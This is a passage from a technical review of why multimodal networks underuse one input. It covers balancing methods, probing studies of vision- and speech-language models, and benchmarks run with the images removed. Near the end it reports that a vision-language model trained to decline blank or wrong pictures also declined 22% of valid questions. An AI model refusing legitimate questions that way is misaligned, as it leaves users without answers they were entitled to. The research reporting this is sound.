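Wei and colleagues go further and argue that the best network should generally be unbalanced. They started from an experiment on CREMA-D in which audio dominated the joint network. Multiplying the audio encoder's gradient by five should have worsened the imbalance and lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose.

Their argument treats the joint prediction as a weighted average of the two modalities' predictions, with weights w₁ and w₂ that are positive and add up to 1. The expected error of a prediction splits into squared bias (how far off it is on average), variance (how much it fluctuates) and noise that no model can remove. They write the variance of the average as

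w₁² × variance₁ + w₂² × variance₂

If the video and audio predictions have uncorrelated errors, the variance of their weighted average is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/variance, so equal weights are best only when the variances are equal. If the video's variance is 1 and the audio's is 3, equal weights give 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is no better than using the video alone. Weights of 0.75 for video and 0.25 for audio give 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75.

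The formula for the best weights is a standard result, but several of the assumptions around it are doubtful:

- It leaves out the covariance, which measures whether the two predictions err together. If the covariance in the example is 1, the best weight for audio is zero, and if it is higher, the best weight is negative.
- Wei and colleagues say that no positive weights can remove the bias, so they choose the weights from the variance alone. But if one modality's prediction is too high by 1 and the other's too low by 1, equal weights cancel the bias exactly. If both err in the same direction, shifting weight to the less biased one still helps.
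- They calculate variance across examples, whereas the usual decomposition measures how much a prediction would change with a different training set. By their definition, a model that gives every clip the same scores has no variance and would deserve all the weight.
- In the experiments, they replace variance with the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is low when a model is confident. A modality that has memorised its training clips will be confident too.

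Asymmetric Representation Learning (ARL), the method based on this argument, increases the gradient of the modality that the network relies on less than it should according to the entropies, and adds unimodal losses. The scores below are accuracies from the ARL paper's runs with the same encoders.

| Dataset | Audio alone | Video alone | Naive joint | OGM-GE | AGM | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
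| CREMA-D | 57.3 | 62.2 | 58.8 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 76.6 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 48.7 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 74.3 |
| AVE | 62.2 | 31.4 | 66.2 | 65.6 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

The best evidence for the argument comes from AVE, where audio is about twice as accurate as video. Two methods that slow the dominant modality made the network worse on AVE. During training with ARL, the network's reliance on audio settled at about three times its reliance on video.

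The experiments do not show that the inverse-variance rule is right. On CREMA-D, adding the unimodal losses without the asymmetric gradients raised accuracy from 58.8% to 67.2%, and the asymmetric gradients alone raised it to 70.2%. So the asymmetric gradients matter, but a different rule for favouring one modality might have worked as well. A simpler explanation for the fivefold experiment is that the audio encoder was undertrained and needed larger steps. Multiplying only the video gradient by five, and both gradients in a separate run, would help show whether the ratio between them explains the result.

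### Treating imbalance and conflict together

Two recent methods combine ideas that earlier researchers treated separately. Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, borrow from the branch of optimisation that deals with competing objectives. They train on

joint loss + λ × the largest gap among the modalities

where a modality's gap is its current unimodal loss minus the lowest loss it could reach, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If video has a loss of 0.9 and could reach 0.3, its gap is 0.6. If audio has a loss of 1.6 and could reach 1.5, its gap is 0.1. The method would train the video encoder harder, even though the audio loss is higher.

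This partly solves a problem with earlier methods, which cannot distinguish an undertrained encoder from an uninformative input. But the rule uses training losses, which can be very low for an encoder that memorises. On Kinetics, where the audio-only network mostly memorised, this rule could give the audio loss a large weight for much of training, whereas Gradient-Blending gave it almost none. Both methods add unimodal losses, but they could have opposite effects on the audio encoder.

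Fernando and colleagues prove that their method converges under certain conditions. They report more balanced performance than earlier methods, with up to 20 times less computing time for the balancing step. In a small linear example with a unimodal phase, their method made the two encoders learn at similar rates.

Gao and colleagues argue that imbalance and gradient conflict hide each other. In their experiments, aligning the modalities' gradients worsened the imbalance, and balancing the modalities increased the conflict. Their method gives larger steps to the modality that has moved less so far. It also brings the gradients closer together where they agree and turns them towards a right angle where they conflict. It scored highest in five of six comparisons, by 1.2 points or less, and came second in the sixth.

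The method measures conflict as the cosine similarity between the gradient for the video features and the gradient for the audio features. This is a problem for late fusion networks that concatenate their features, because the two gradients then describe different features, and the order of the features within each modality is arbitrary. Reordering the audio features, along with their classifier weights, would leave the network's predictions unchanged but could turn agreement into conflict. The method's gains therefore don't show that conflict between separate encoders was holding these networks back.

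## Do large pretrained models underuse an input for the same reasons?

Most of the networks in the earlier sections learned from all their inputs at once and chose from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in ordinary sentences, and engineers build them in stages. Engineers train a language model on a huge amount of text, then use a small network called an adapter to connect it to an image encoder already trained on pictures. The adapter converts the encoder's output into vectors like those the language model uses for tokens (pieces of words). The language model then processes the picture's tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence, so fusion happens inside its transformer layers. The loss in this last stage measures how well the model predicts the words of the answer. Speech-language models have a speech encoder in place of the image encoder.

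The inputs also have different roles. In a clip of drumming, the images and the sound are both evidence for the same label, whereas a question about an image specifies the task and reveals the answer only by accident. As in earlier work on visual question answering, this makes claim (a) hard to test, so most of the evidence on large models is about claim (c), that the output barely depends on one of the inputs.

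### Which explanations could still apply?

The capacity explanation is much weaker for large pretrained models. A language model with seven billion weights is far larger than the image encoder attached to it, and engineers often freeze that encoder, so adding images hardly changes how many weights training can adjust. Differences in overfitting matter less for the same reason, though they could matter again if engineers fine-tune the whole system.

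Theories of learning order address which modality a network learns first when every encoder starts from small random weights. In large pretrained models, the order is fixed in advance because the language model has finished most of its training before it receives any images.

Gradient imbalance is the explanation that applies best to large pretrained models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compares the best possible model with the best model that ignores the picture. The difference between their losses equals the information that the picture carries about the answer once the question is known. Suppose 90% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and 10% are green. On "What color is the banana?", a model that ignores the picture can reach an average loss of 0.33, so using the picture lowers the loss by at most 0.33. If the question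 is which of four equally common animals is in the picture, using the picture can lower the loss by 1.39. The banana question also gives the part of the network that processes the picture little to learn from except the green bananas, just as an audio encoder learns mainly from the clips that the video encoder gets wrong.

This result is about the best achievable losses, so it does not show which model training will find. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the pretrained language model starts close to its best loss, leaving the visual side with little gradient, but their proof does not cover that step.

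The way the gradient reaches image tokens could add to the problem. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that the usual loss gives these tokens no gradient in the last layer. In earlier layers, they receive gradient only through their influence on the words the model has to predict. Training therefore does little to correct the tokens for parts of the image that those words barely attend to.

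Direct gradient measurements are harder to interpret. *Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains* (2026) cites a finding that the average gradient of a language token is about ten times that of a vision token. But a picture usually has hundreds of tokens and a question a few dozen, so the picture as a whole could still have a comparable influence.

Transformers may also have a problem that the 2020 classifiers did not. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) found that image encoders produce much longer vectors than those for text, and that the adapters it examined reduced this difference but did not remove it. Each transformer layer adds an update to a token's vector, and an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. A perpendicular update of length 10 turns a vector of length 10 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 100 by only about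 6. The paper argues that this difference in length causes visual information to be lost.

### A halfway case with frozen encoders

In *See-Saw Modality Balance* (2025), Kwon, Kim and colleagues studied networks that fall between the 2020 classifiers and today's language models. They froze a pretrained image encoder and a pretrained text encoder, concatenated their features, and trained only the layers above. They tested the network with one input blanked. The table also gives scores for their remedy, BalGrad.

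| Dataset | Training | Both inputs | Image missing | Text missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | ordinary | 76.0 | 13.0 | 63.5 |
| Food-101 | BalGrad | 80.3 | 25.5 | 65.0 |
| Hateful Memes | ordinary | 65.1 | 64.3 | 55.6 |
| Hateful Memes | BalGrad | 67.4 | 65.9 | 57.6 |
| MM-IMDb | ordinary | 44.1 | 18.9 | 18.4 |
| MM-IMDb | BalGrad | 43.2 | 18.8 | 17.5 |

On Hateful Memes, the ordinary network lost less than a point without the image, which is close to claim (c). On Food-101, it relied mostly on the image and lost 12.5 points without any text. The transformer that Ma and colleagues tested on the same dataset relied much more on the text, so how much each input matters depends on the model as well as the data. Because the encoders were frozen, the imbalance must come from the features or from the layers above.

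Kwon and colleagues blame gradients that differ in size or direction between modalities. Their method, BalGrad, adds a loss that pulls each modality's predictions towards the other's, with more pull on the weaker one. When the main gradient opposes this new loss, BalGrad removes the opposing part.

The evidence for conflict between the modalities is weak. The BalGrad paper's formula for the change in loss includes the product of the image and text gradients in the final classifier. But with concatenated features and a linear classifier, the two inputs have separate weights, so that product is zero. The conflict the paper measured, on 66% of training steps for Food-101 and 78% for Hateful Memes, was between the main loss and a loss that BalGrad adds, which an ordinary network doesn't have.

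### When the information gets through but the answer doesn't use it

In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Jayadev Billa examined two speech-language models and three vision-language models, all built on language models with seven or eight billion weights. Billa trained linear probes at four points between the encoder's output and the language model's last layer, to see what information survived.

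Much of the information from the audio and images remained inside the models. In the last layer of Ultravox, a speech model, a probe identified the speaker 22 times as often as chance would. In a vision model, a probe named the category of an object 79% of the time, compared with 1.4% by chance. But in both speech models, the layers of the language model roughly doubled the accuracy of probes for the words spoken and reduced the accuracy of probes for the speaker by 8% to 39%.

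The clearest result is on emotion recognition. Ultravox named the emotion in CREMA-D's acted speech only 17.3% of the time, about what random guessing among six emotions would give. A probe of its last layer reached 55.7%, so the model had information about emotion that its answers didn't use. Billa then briefly fine-tuned the language model on emotion questions with LoRA, leaving the encoder and adapter unchanged. Accuracy on held-out clips rose to 61.8%, while the probe rose only to 63.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using information that was already present.

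Billa explains this by comparing the language model to a receiver given a kind of signal it wasn't designed for. The language model learned to respond to the kinds of variation that occur in text, and the extra variation in speech or pictures acts as noise. To test this, Billa removed the directions in the adapter's output that vary much more for speech or pictures than for text.

| Model | Share of variation removed | Change in loss | Change after removing random directions |
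|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 97.6% | −0.1% | +0.2% |
| Ultravox | 63.6% | −1.4% | +0.3% |
| Prismatic with DINOv2 (images) | 71.0% | −11.1% | −5.1% |

Removing nearly all the variation in Qwen2-Audio's speech input made almost no difference, which supports the claim that the model hardly used that variation. The evidence that such variation does harm comes mainly from the image model, where Billa also got nearly half the improvement by removing directions at random.

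Two of the paper's other conclusions go too far. It compares two vision models that differ only in their encoder, one of which had learned to match pictures with text. The language model used the text-matched encoder's features better, for example when probes counted objects. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is the language model, not the encoder's alignment with text, but an experiment that changes only the encoder cannot show that the encoder is unimportant. The paper also proposes a score to rank models by how badly they collapse, but it gives the better of these two models 53.7 and the worse one 20.2, which is the wrong order.

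This failure is therefore different from the one in jointly trained classifiers. In the VGGSound experiment, the probe showed that the video encoder had learned too little. In Ultravox, the probe succeeded but the model still answered incorrectly, so a method that gives the encoder more gradient would target the wrong part of the model.

### Current models without the picture

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and gave the questions to four leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail, which the paper calls a mirage. Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with three billion weights on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading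 multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average.

These figures overstate how little the models use pictures, partly because models get some answers right by guessing. With five answer options, a model that scores 60% with pictures and guesses at random without them would still score about 20%, a third of its original accuracy. Asadi and colleagues also built cleaner benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models got right without the image. This removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, but 49% would have been removed if all three models had guessed at random. In a similar test by Ahmed and colleagues, at least one of five models answered 61% of multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, fewer than the 70% expected from random guessing.

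Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures in *Science Edge Evaluation*, using a benchmark of laboratory images such as spectra and microscope pictures. They removed or revised questions that could be answered from the text alone, then tested 28 models on the remaining 1,116 questions with and without the images. The study first appeared in August 2026, and its November version includes the newest models.

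| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without | Responses without images that withheld an answer because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9 | 31.4 | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | 19.9 | 48.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 19.2 | 48.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2 | 24.5 | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0 | 12.8 | 51.2% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3 | 15.6 | 0.5% |

All 28 models did worse without the images, by 14.5 points on average, so these models are not simply ignoring them. But the size of the drop is a poor way to rank models. GPT-6 Astra lost 34 points and Gemini 4 Argon lost 24, but Astra declined to answer nearly half the questions, which the scoring counts as wrong. Astra was right on about 38% of the questions it answered.

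Other tests from 2026 show how much the result depends on the questions. The questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) were written to resist guessing, and six open models' scores fell to between 1% and 9% without the image. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models including Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 57% to 94% with the image and 49% to 60% without it, so the better models must owe most of their lead to the images.

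If a model scores high without the picture, the text was enough to answer the questions. The model may still use the picture when it has one, just as a person who knows that most bananas are yellow still notices a green one.

### Misreading a picture and ignoring it

A model that misreads the numbers in a graph has a different problem from one that answers without using the graph, but both give wrong answers. In some cases, removing the graph also barely changes either model's score, so the removal test can't tell them apart. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that removing the images barely changed scores on three of its tasks but lowered scores by up to 60 points on others. On one of those three tasks, all three models scored 0% even with the images, so their scores could not fall. Intern-S1 Pro's 0.7-point drop in the table above is similarly ambiguous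 because its score was so low to begin with.

Han and colleagues sorted their models' errors by type. In the most common type, which made up a third of a typical model's errors, the model read the image imprecisely, for example by taking a wrong value from a spectrum. In about a fifth of errors, the model gave a familiar scientific answer that the image contradicted. Only this second type resembles modality collapse. But the labels come from the text of each response, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

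Billa's comparison of a probe with the model's own answers separates the two problems better. If the model answers wrongly and a probe can't recover the information either, the encoder or the adapter has probably lost it. If the probe can recover it, the model is failing to use information it has.

High accuracy on a partly damaged picture also doesn't show that the model ignores the picture. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a LLaVA model answered 94% of yes/no questions correctly with the full image and 88% with black masking set at 50%. With no image, it answered "no" to everything and scored 50%. The unmasked part was evidently enough for most questions.

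### When another input makes the answer worse

The closest match to claim (a) is a large model that does worse when it receives more inputs. *OmniGUI* (2026) tested models that operate a smartphone. When a still image was enough to choose the next action, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Omni did better with the image alone than when they also received sound and video. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) gave models reasoning problems in which one input held the decisive fact and the others held distractions. The models did best when everything was in text, worst when everything was in pictures, and in between when the facts were spread across inputs.

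These drops occur in a single trained model when its inputs change, whereas the 2020 drop came from comparing networks trained on different inputs. So the new results show that extra input can lower a trained model's performance, but not that training on that input caused harm.

An extra input could mislead a model through a confident error that overrides the other modalities, which Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call sabotage in *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*. They ask a large model to judge each modality separately, giving candidate labels and assessing its own reliability. A simple rule then combines the judgements and shows which modalities supported a right answer and which led to a wrong one. In a case study on recognising emotions, they found consistent differences in how reliable the modalities were. Sabotage is nearly the opposite of ignoring an input, because the model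 gives a bad input too much weight. The rule combines the judgements outside the model, so the results may not describe what happens when the model fuses the inputs itself.

### What carries over?

Large models sometimes answer from the text when the evidence is in the picture or the voice, but the strongest current models depend heavily on images when the questions require them. The cause is the same only in a general sense. When one input already predicts the answer, minimizing the loss does little to make a model learn from another. The 2020 classifiers learned one modality faster during joint training. A language model has already learned text before joint training begins, and the training questions determine how much the pictures can add. *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs* (2025) offers preliminary support, reporting that the gap between text-based and picture-based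 performance widened during standard training. It attributes this to training examples whose text repeats what is in the picture.

*Modal Aphasia* (2025), which studies a separate problem with memory for images, also treats the two literatures as describing different failures that share the name "modality imbalance".

The survey by Sim and colleagues lists four factors behind the underuse of an input, and three of them concern the data or the task: biased datasets, coarse or unreliable training labels, and tasks that don't require the picture. The fourth, "model behavior", mostly covers observations such as higher attention to text, which describe the problem more than they explain it. In one case from the survey, a model trained on 4 million examples that link words to regions of a picture did better than a model trained on 129 million pictures with only general captions.

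Ahmed and colleagues also changed the training examples. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary questions with the right pictures, it answered as if a blank or wrong picture were the right one 96% of the time, up from 45%. Adding examples in which the correct response to such a picture was to decline cut the rate to 6%, but the model then also declined 22% of valid questions. Training on the contrast between right and wrong pictures, as their theory about the loss calls for, left the rate close to its starting level, so the improvement does not confirm the theory.

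The 2020 and 2022 explanations apply most directly to models that generate both images and text, because these have a separate loss for each modality and both losses train the same weights. *Pareto LoRA* (2026) fine-tuned one such model, Emu2, on both kinds of output and compared it with versions fine-tuned on text or images alone. The jointly tuned model did worse than the text-only version on text and worse than the image-only version on images, with a larger gap on images. During joint tuning, the text loss had much larger gradients on the shared weights than the image loss, the same imbalance that Javaloy and colleagues had corrected in their generative models.
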